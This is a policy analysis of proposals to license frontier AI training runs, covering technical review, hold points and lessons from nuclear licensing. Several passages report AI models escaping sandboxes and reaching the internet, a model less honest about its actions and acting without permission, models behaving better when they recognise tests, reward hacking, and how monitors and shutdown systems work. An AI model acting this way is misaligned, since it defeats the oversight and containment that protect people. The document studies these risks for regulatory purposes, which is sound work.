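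Press accounts differ on whether developers would then need permission to train a model or only to deploy it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, mentions federal approval only for deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes two steps: authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model, then approval before deployment. Wilkins's (2026) *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* also describes what would amount to a permit to work on advanced AI.

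The proposal would probably require permission at both stages. The sponsors want the agency's rules to cover both development and deployment, and the Associated Press report does not rule this out. However, the sponsors' summary does not mention a training permit, so some doubt remains.

The Secretary of the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could change the threshold as the technology develops, according to Wilkins. AI companies would have to give the Secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. The worst offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

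The bill's definition of superintelligence determines which systems are banned, and no permit could authorise a banned system. The sponsors have described the definition in two ways. In their summary, the term covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A model that only equals people at many tasks would meet the first definition but might not meet the second.

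Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. Like ControlAI's prohibitions, they depend on what a system can do, so officials reviewing a proposed run would have to predict whether it would produce an illegal system. They would rely on the same uncertain forecasts that Salvador's Board would use.

The bill was still in committee in early November 2026. Wilkins reported that it was gaining momentum after the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, but that moderate Democrats might not support it. If the current Congress doesn't pass this bill and S. 2938 before it ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

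### Anthropic's alternatives

Under Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, only a federal judge could halt a model, so officials would have to make their case in court. Under a licensing system, the developer has to convince officials instead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with an outline on 30 November that includes a risk assessment before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor. The wait would address a gap in rules that apply only at public release, since a company can use a finished model for its own research without releasing it. ControlAI would prohibit that research use entirely. Salvador treats internal use as deployment that needs approval, and lists unauthorised internal use among the main ways a company might evade the system.

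### How the approval steps compare

| Proposal | Object approved | Moment | Reviewer | Decider | Standard | If the body stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe*, training gate | Run above 10^26 FLOP | Before training | Board of outside experts and officials | Same Board | Credible forecasts; adequate safety and security | Developer must wait |
| *Certified Safe*, release gate | Finished model | Before deployment | Same Board | Same Board | Every requirement in the Certification Basis | Developer must wait |
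| Belfield, final stage | Frontier run | Before training | Independent assessors or auditors | Regulators | Risks low enough; no measure given | Developer must wait |
| ControlAI, training licence | Run above 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Not stated | Regulator; person or committee not stated | Risk plans that match the Seoul commitments | Not stated |
| S. 2938 | None; developer must cooperate with testing | Before deployment | Department of Energy | None | Participation and disclosure | A developer that has cooperated may deploy |
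| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI systems | Before deployment, and probably before development | New department, with expert advice | New department | Department to write the rules | Pause continues until the rules exist |

The largest gap, shown in the last column, is the lack of deadlines for regulators. Salvador's proposal sets deadlines for the developer, and missing one may delay final certification, but it sets none for the Board's decision on whether training can start. Belfield's and ControlAI's proposals set no time limit for regulators either. Since a developer in these systems cannot lawfully begin without permission, an overworked or reluctant regulator could block a run without refusing it or giving a reason. American chip export rules, by contrast, treat a department that does not respond in time as having no objection.

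ControlAI's proposal leaves the most unspecified, including who would review an application and who would decide it. Belfield names the people who might review a run but gives no measure of acceptable risk. Sanders and Casar would have a department that does not yet exist set the standard, so a developer could not tell from their summary what it would have to show to end the pause on its own work.

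## What would technical reviewers examine before and during a run?

Reviewers of a training run must start before there is a model to test and continue while the model is changing. No regulator appears to have carried out such a review. The closest practice is inside OpenAI, which tightened its internal controls after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

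A licensing body could extend that practice into a review with seven steps. Staff would check that the application is complete, send the developer written questions, recalculate its forecasts and inspect its security. A separate team would look for flaws in the safety case, and the reviewers would then write up their findings. If the body granted a licence, the run would pause at each of several hold points until testers had examined a checkpoint. Nuclear regulators also use hold points.

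Suppose a developer applies to pretrain a model with 10^12 active parameters (those it uses for each token) on 10^14 tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, then by six, gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 30 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The developer has 200,000 chips, and each achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice. Together they would need 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

### Completeness and written questions

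In the completeness check, staff confirm that the developer has supplied the design, timetable, forecasts and security evidence that *Certified Safe* would require, along with a safety case and a plan for testing checkpoints. They make no judgement about safety. The developer can prepare all of this before training, but it is harder to know whether the planned tests suit the model, because their designers have to guess which abilities will appear.

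Reviewers then write to the developer about gaps and weak points. They could usefully ask for internal dissents and the developer's response to each objection. They could also ask for "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. OpenAI's guidelines include both dissents and pre-mortems, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

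Written answers also avoid a problem that outside evaluators already face. Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models, cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A regulator could rely on a signed answer and penalise the developer if it proved false. At this stage, though, the answers can only contain facts about earlier models and predictions about the new one.

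### Recalculating the forecasts

Reviewers can check the compute estimate against the hardware. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip is about 40% of peak speed. At the 50% that the European Commission assumes, the same chips would produce about 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 87 days, nearly a quarter more than the developer declared. Reviewers would want utilisation records from earlier runs on the cluster. Once training starts, they could compare the developer's logs with the data centre's usage reports. Belfield suggests that auditors also inspect the chips for tampering and check that their findings match those reports.

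Capability is harder to forecast. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes early, accurate forecasts of GPT-4's final prediction error, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and of its pass rate on a set of coding problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth. But on another test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

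A thousandth of the compute in the example is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about two hours on the full cluster. Reviewers could therefore have the developer repeat some of its small runs under observation, then fit the curve themselves. This would expose a careless or dishonest forecast, but it would not reveal an ability that small models do not show at all. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-2-XL, a model from before 2020, scored 32.4%, which gave forecasters very little to extrapolate from, and by 2024 the best models had reached about 90%.

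The quantity that developers can forecast best is closely related to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's leaders have proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set capability limits, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, because they come from its internal code. A licensing body would need its own private text to measure perplexity, and separate tests for dangerous abilities.

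Alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend, may not improve from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Reviewers could not have predicted this by extrapolating from the earlier model's results.

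### Security and containment

Reviewers have to check that the model's weights are protected from theft and that the model cannot reach systems outside the cluster. Much of the evidence is available before training. Inspectors can examine the buildings, access lists and network rules, and can use existing models to attack the defences.

Technical reviewers might look for safeguards like those OpenAI currently uses. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains frontier models without live internet access. The models work in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can do, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out.

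A developer's own checks can miss weaknesses. The journalist Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning under tighter controls on 1 October. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It is unclear how serious these were, but the episode supports sending independent inspectors to a cluster even after the developer has cleared it.

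Reviewers would also measure how quickly the developer notices and stops a breach. In September, before those controls were in place, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed records of the July attack through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September result is stronger evidence, because OpenAI ran the replay already knowing how the July attack had unfolded.

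OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If a serious violation seems likely and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A central system called Control Room can then stop the model within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers.

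Even if a developer meets these targets, a model could keep acting for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Nobody can judge whether that is short enough without knowing how much damage the model could do in an hour, and for a new model this requires a checkpoint. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers.

### How a safety case for training differs

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning. Researchers at Anthropic suggest that a safety case would ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system.

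In a safety case for release, the developer argues that a finished model is safe for particular users and tasks, and can test that model to support the argument. In a safety case for training, the developer has to show that training can safely continue to the next hold point inside a particular cluster. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important once people use the model for real work.

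Suppose the danger is that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks. Before training, the developer might argue that the model will not be capable of them, but this argument rests entirely on the forecast. Tests at the first hold point can support or refute it. If the model turns out to be capable, the developer must instead argue that the cluster would contain the model even if it attempted an attack.

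Some models need a strong training case even if nobody plans to release them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans.

OpenAI's September guidelines describe some of the evidence reviewers could request. Developers should check training data and scoring systems for "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. They should also keep unalterable records of what agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Reviewers could inspect samples of these checks and records. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a licensing body would have to write its own for applications to pretrain models. OpenAI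 treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### The challenge team and its findings

People who helped prepare a safety case may overlook its weaknesses, so a separate team should test it. The team looks for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are facts or arguments that would make one of the safety case's claims fail. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence in an argument that a model is unable to help with cyber misuse.

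Reviewers would need to understand how the claims in a safety case depend on each other before giving the licensing body a single confidence figure. Suppose a safety case depends on four claims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. The chance that all four are true is about 81% if the claims are independent, but could be anywhere between 80% and 95% if they are not, depending on how much they tend to fail together.

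Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates for individual claims easier to reproduce with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. They used language models in place of the experts. The models may share mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to produce numbers can improve a safety case, which is a good reason to include the exercise in a review without tying approval to the result.

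OpenAI began a real test of this kind in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

- Training gave the models no incentive to do so.
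- Demanding tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will have access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and can speak to researchers. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

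A challenge team that began a four-month assessment on the first day of the 87-day run in the example would report after the run had ended. It would have to do most of its work beforehand, using earlier models and the developer's methods, and agree on a much shorter set of tests for the hold points.

The reviewers' report should list the claims they confirmed, those they rejected and those they could not check. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a useful model because Apollo's published reports will cover questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. In a licensing system, the decision-makers could see the full report while the public sees the redacted one.

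Under the guidelines described in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would review a training run, and each could veto it. A licensing body's reviewers would instead recommend whether to approve the run and on what conditions. The most useful part of their pre-training report may be the conditions, particularly the point at which the run should stop and which test results would be acceptable.

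### Hold points in an 87-day run

Many developers already promise something similar to a hold point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes their commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the developer has suitable safeguards. A licence would also set the timing of each hold and let the regulator decide when training could resume.

In the example, the licensing body sets hold points at 10%, 25% and 50% of the planned compute. At each one, testers run a checkpoint on 500 private cybersecurity tasks and record the percentage it completes. The forecasts below are invented and assume that the score rises by 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The licence allows results within five percentage points of the forecast.

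| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Day of training | Forecast score | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 × 10^25 | 9 | 20% | 15–25% |
| 25% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 22 | 30% | 25–35% |
| 50% | 3 × 10^26 | 43 | 37.5% | 32.5–42.5% |
| End | 6 × 10^26 | 87 | 45% | 40–50% |

The developer's security and containment are therefore adequate for a model that scores up to 50%. Suppose the first checkpoint scores 20%, as expected, but the second scores 38%, three points above the accepted range. The run stays paused while testers repeat the test with new tasks, in case the training data included some of the original ones.

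If the result holds up, the developer has to revise its forecast. If the score keeps rising at the original rate, the finished model would score about 53%. A line through the two results is steeper and predicts a final score of about 65%. Both figures exceed the level the safeguards were designed for. On the steeper line, the model would reach 50% after about 46% of the planned compute, just before the next scheduled stop.

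The licensing body could refuse to let the run continue until the developer strengthens its safeguards. Alternatively, it could let the run continue to a new hold point at 40%, where even the steeper forecast gives a score of about 47%. This would give the developer time to improve the safeguards without leaving the chips idle.

The width of the accepted range should depend on the number of tasks. A model whose true success rate is 30% will rarely complete exactly 30% of any set. With 500 independent tasks, chance alone would put its score more than five percentage points from 30% about 1.3% of the time. With 100 tasks, this would happen about 23% of the time, so a five-point range would cause the developer many needless delays.

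### When a model recognises a test

A score below the accepted range also needs investigation. Training may have gone badly, or the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. An unfinished checkpoint usually needs extra training to follow instructions, and rushing that training could make the score misleadingly low. The model may also have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

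Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Training against this behaviour cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models misbehaved less when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it treated the situation as real. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

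OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits that would block a run if exceeded. A licensing body could similarly refuse to count a reassuring result if more than a certain share of the model's answers mentioned being tested. This works only if the model's written reasoning remains informative, so the guidelines also recommend hiding that reasoning from the automated graders used in training. If a grader rewarded acceptable-looking reasoning, the model could learn to leave out its real intentions.

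Another weakness of short tests is that a model that can work for days on one problem could easily pass a set of one-hour tasks at a hold point and still behave badly on a longer one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

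### What a stop costs

Longer tests are expensive if the chips sit idle. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 200,000 chips cost $9.6 million a day, so a five-day stop costs about $48 million. The whole run would cost about $833 million without stops. Stopping for five days at each of the three hold points would add $144 million, or 17%, and extend the run from 87 days to 102.

That cost is substantial, but OpenAI has voluntarily accepted long delays. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Two idle weeks on the cluster in the example would cost about $134 million.

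A licensing body could reduce the cost by letting training continue during the tests. Five days is about 6% of the run, so results from the 25% checkpoint would arrive when the run was about 31% complete. At that point, even the surprisingly capable model in the example would have been well below the level its safeguards could handle. This makes sense when the forecast leaves a wide margin, but it is risky when the model is close to the limit or when reviewers doubt that the cluster can contain it.

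### Reinforcement learning and continuous training

Hold points can be set as percentages of compute for pretraining because the developer decides in advance how many tokens to use. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the model's attempts, at about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with six for training on one. If the model in the example generated 10^13 tokens and trained on a tenth of them, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 4% of the pretraining compute, so the whole stage could finish without reaching a hold point set at 10% of that figure.

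Reinforcement learning after pretraining could change the model's behaviour considerably. After withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and develop future models from it. A licensing body that had approved the pretraining would need to examine each of these later runs. It would also need to repeat the containment review, because reinforcement learning often gives models tools and lets them act. Hold points could depend on events, such as the addition of a new tool or a five-point rise in a dangerous capability score since the last test.

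Continuous training has no planned compute total, so hold points can't be set as percentages of it. A body could require a test after every 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount before the first hold point in the example, but the cluster would use that much every nine days of training. With a five-day stop each time, it would be idle more than a third of the time. Reviewers would have to run most tests alongside training and stop the run only for a surprising result or a major change in the model's tools.

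Control Room suggests how a regulator could enforce this. OpenAI gives each research task its own identifier, and any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. The software that runs the model checks for permission before producing an answer, so withdrawing permission stops the task. If a licensing body could also withdraw permission, it would not have to rely on staff to carry out an order to stop. It would still need independent inspections to make sure nobody was running models outside the system.

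## How does nuclear licensing separate expert review from the decision?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) splits the work of licensing a new reactor among four groups. Its staff do the technical review, a committee of outside experts gives advice, a panel of judges hears any legal challenge, and five commissioners vote on the license. The advisers have never had the power to stop a reactor, and recent reforms have narrowed what they review. In Britain, the same inspectors' office reviews a plant and makes the decision. It keeps control through hold points, which are stages that work cannot pass without the office's permission.

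### From application to vote

TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is a recent example. The company applied for a construction permit in March 2024, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. The reactor uses liquid sodium as a coolant. Most commercial reactors use ordinary water, and the NRC had not approved a commercial design with any other coolant in more than 40 years.

NRC staff checked that TerraPower's construction permit application was complete enough to review and formally accepted it on 14 May 2024. Engineers and other specialists then wrote a safety evaluation, which explains whether the design meets the NRC's rules. They expected to take 27 months but finished in less than 19, on 1 December 2025, according to *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*, a press release from the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power.

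Staff can also stop an application themselves. In January 2022 they denied one from the start-up Oklo because the company had not supplied enough safety information.

The outside experts sit on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which Congress established in 1957. By law, it must advise the NRC on reactor hazards and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. A subcommittee first works through the technical details with the NRC's staff. The full committee then discusses the case and sends a public letter to the NRC chairman.

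One such letter, the ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), followed six months of closed subcommittee meetings about a plan to rewrite many reactor rules. The committee supported the plan overall but found specific gaps. For example, the draft guidance did not make clear how to treat a power surge in a very small reactor that fails to shut down, which could be much more serious than a loss of cooling. The committee ended the letter by saying it did not want a reply.

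The commissioners can reject this advice. But the rules for some licences require them to receive the committee's report before deciding, so the committee could delay a licence by failing to report.

State governments and people who live near a proposed reactor can challenge the application by raising a "contention", a specific dispute about facts or law. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit the contention. If it does, it hears evidence and can rule against the licence or require changes. The board settles only the disputed points and does not repeat the staff's whole review. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners.

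The law requires a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit for a commercial reactor, even if nobody objects. At Kemmerer, the commissioners' review, hearing and vote took another three months. They authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, and the NRC says its staff issued it five days later.

| Group | Main job | Can it stop a new reactor? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff | Review the whole application | Yes, by denying it; the applicant can ask for a hearing |
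| Advisory committee | Advise on safety | No, though a late report can cause delay |
| Licensing board | Rule on admitted challenges | Yes, on the disputed points, subject to appeal |
| Commissioners | Decide whether to authorise the permit or licence | Yes, by majority vote |

A body that licenses training runs could have outside experts publish their advice in a letter, as in nuclear licensing, without giving them a veto. Commissioners could still reject a warning, but they would know that anyone could read it. Publishing these letters would be harder for AI because a letter about a model's weaknesses might help people attack the model.

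### One licence or two

Kemmerer is following the older, two-step route. TerraPower has permission to build and plans to apply for an operating licence in 2027 or early 2028, according to News From The States. The NRC can grant a construction permit for a preliminary design because it will examine the final design before the plant operates. Construction can start sooner this way, but the company risks spending billions of dollars on a reactor it may not be allowed to run.

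The alternative is a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The company has to settle much more of the design before it applies. Its licence then lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must undergo, and the acceptance criteria it must meet. For example, if the company promises that a set of pipes can withstand a certain pressure, the licence might specify a pressure test and require that nothing leaks.

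The company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion. Opponents can request another hearing at this point, but the hearing normally covers whether the plant meets the criteria, not whether the criteria were right. The process can still take more than ten years, as it did for the Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia, which received its combined licence in February 2012 and permission to load fuel in August 2022.

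For a training run, pre-set criteria would work best for the data centre. If the developer promises that the cluster has no internet connection, the licence could require an independent team to spend two weeks trying to reach the internet from inside it, and allow training to start only if the team failed. Such criteria would be much harder to write for the model itself.

The two-step route suits an AI model better. A developer could get one licence to pretrain the model, based on forecasts, and later apply for another to let it use tools or carry out research inside the company. The second decision would be based on tests of the model itself. Like TerraPower, the developer would already have spent heavily by then, about $833 million in the earlier example of an 87-day run.

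### Changes without fresh permission

An operator replaces parts and revises procedures throughout a reactor's life. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, usually called 10 CFR 50.59, lets it make some of these changes without applying to amend its licence. It cannot use this option if the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. For other changes, it works through eight questions:

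- Four ask whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or equipment failure that the safety analysis already covers.
- Two ask whether it could cause a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a different result.
- One asks whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- One asks whether it would depart from the methods used in the safety analysis.

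The operator needs the NRC's permission if the answer to any of these questions is yes. Otherwise it can go ahead, but it must keep a written explanation that inspectors can check.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical risk estimates to answer the questions about likelihood. Each change would have to add less than 5 × 10^-7, or one in two million, to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor's core. The plant's total would have to stay below 10^-4, or one in 10,000. This second limit caps how far small increases can add up. A plant that began at 5 × 10^-5 could make about 100 changes, each just under the first limit, before reaching the second.

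The ACRS supported using these numbers but was concerned about the rest of the test, which would require the operator to show that the plant kept adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection. Showing this takes considerable judgement, which NRC staff currently check when they review requests for permission. The committee recommended that inspectors look closely at the first changes operators approve for themselves.

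A similar test could apply to changes in a training plan. In the earlier example, the licence is based on a forecast that the finished model will complete 45% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the safeguards are adequate up to 50%. The developer could make a change by itself unless the change raised the forecast above 50%, gave the model a new way to cause harm, or altered the method of measuring risk.

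| Change | Effect | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace broken chips with identical ones | None on the forecast or containment | No |
| Train on 5% more tokens | Forecast rises from 45% to about 45.5% | No |
| Train on twice as many tokens | Forecast rises to about 52.5% | Yes |
| Give the model a web browser during reinforcement learning | New route out of the cluster | Yes |
| Replace the cybersecurity tasks with a different set | Results no longer comparable with the forecast | Yes |

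This test also needs a limit on the total increase, because fifteen successive increases of 5% would more than double the number of tokens, although none would look important alone.

Changes to the scoring procedure in reinforcement learning would be the hardest cases. A small adjustment might reward the model for deceiving its users, and no calculation could rule this out beforehand. Requiring permission for each change could overwhelm the reviewers, since developers may adjust these procedures often.

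Another part of the NRC's July proposal could help avoid this problem. The NRC now approves many of the computer models that companies use in safety calculations. Under the proposal, it would approve a company's process for checking such models, and the company could then make some changes to them without further review. A licensing body could likewise approve a developer's process for testing changes to its scoring procedures, then inspect a sample. The ACRS notes that the NRC's approach may be difficult for companies with new types of reactor, because they have little operating experience to check their models against. AI developers would have the same difficulty with a new training method.

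### Hold points in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Most require the operator to make and follow adequate arrangements for a subject, such as training staff or dealing with emergencies, without prescribing a particular design or procedure.

Several conditions allow ONR to set hold points. Where appropriate, an operator must divide both construction and commissioning (testing the plant and bringing it into use) into stages. ONR can then require its formal consent before the operator starts the next stage. Typical hold points come before the operator pours the first safety-related concrete, loads fuel or starts the first chain reaction. Operators also need consent to restart a reactor after certain planned shutdowns.

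ONR can reserve this power for steps that would be dangerous or hard to reverse, and leave the operator to control the others. The operator also sorts proposed modifications by their importance to safety, and ONR can require the operator to get its agreement before making the most serious ones. This serves a similar purpose to the American change test, but gives ONR more freedom to choose what it reviews.

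Britain separates review from decision less than the United States does. Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess the evidence, and a senior inspector there grants or refuses consent without a vote by outside commissioners. The operator must also have its own nuclear safety committee, which provides some independent advice. If the operator intends to reject that advice, it must tell ONR and explain why.

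For training runs, the British method has the advantage of speed. At Kemmerer, the commissioners voted 93 days after the staff finished its safety evaluation. The training run in the example lasts only 87 days and has three hold points. Commissioners could vote on the original licence, but a smaller group or a single official would have to decide whether to release each hold. A named official from outside the testing team could do this, so that the people who ran the tests would not also approve the result.

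### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to speed up licensing. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which requires a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The order also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to revise its regulations. In March 2026 officials said they were on course to meet that date, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

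If the NRC misses a deadline for a decision, the order caps the hourly fees the agency can collect from the applicant, but the applicant does not automatically get its licence. This would suit training licences better than the chip-export rule, under which silence counts as no objection. Regulators would have a reason to hurry, but an unfinished review would not count as evidence that a run was safe.

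#### Hearings

The NRC has changed both kinds of hearing. Only Congress can abolish the mandatory hearing, but the NRC has loosened its requirements. Under its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in effect since May, the commissioners no longer have to make particular environmental findings at the hearing, and they can hold it earlier, while the staff are still working. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends eliminating the mandatory hearing.

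Another rule covers hearings on challenges in cases announced from 3 December 2026. The most complex hearings should finish within 18 months, simpler ones within 12 and the simplest within six, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). A hearing will start soon after a board admits a challenge, without waiting for the staff to complete their review. The NRC says many earlier hearings took years.

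The test for admitting a challenge has not changed, and the NRC dropped a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations. But opponents may have to argue their case before reading the staff's conclusions. They will also lose the file of documents that staff used to provide for each hearing, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Even the six-month hearing would last about twice as long as the example training run, so most challenges to a run would have to come before it started.

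#### The advisory committee

Executive Order 14300 also directed the NRC to reduce the ACRS to the minimum that the law requires. A rule published on 17 November 2026 limits the committee's reviews to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC will no longer have to send the committee applications to renew reactor licences. The committee will also stop its regular reviews of NRC safety research, and it will lose the right to recommend a new rule and get a response within 90 days. The changes take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

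Supporters want the experts to spend their time where it is most useful. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) had already recommended a narrower focus and fewer subcommittee and full-committee meetings on the same matter. Committee chairman Greg Halnon says the rule reflects the committee's mission, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

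The argument for saving money is weaker, since the NRC estimates total savings of $16.1 million, or less than $400,000 a year after discounting. The committee can also be most useful when it looks beyond the question staff have asked. In its July letter, it challenged draft guidance stating that a reactor that meets the existing rules automatically has enough layers of protection. This is true of the large water-cooled reactors the NRC wrote those rules for, but the committee saw no clear reason it would hold for new designs. If the committee loses the right to choose its own subjects, it may have fewer chances to find such mistakes.

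The new rule also excludes physical security and threat assessment from the committee's reviews. An advisory committee on AI training would need to review both because of the risk of theft.

#### Speed and staff

Critics of the wider reforms worry that a shrinking agency will have to work faster. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Senators at the same hearing asked whether staff might skip steps.

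Critics also opposed an October rule that lets applicants reuse data from reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and Defense. The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the sceptics, and opponents feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still make its own evaluation and had not lowered any safety standard.

The Kemmerer review is evidence for the reformers' view that reviews can be faster, since the staff finished about eight months early. No one can yet tell whether a faster review is as thorough, because the plant has not operated and a design mistake might not become apparent for years.

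### Where the comparison fails

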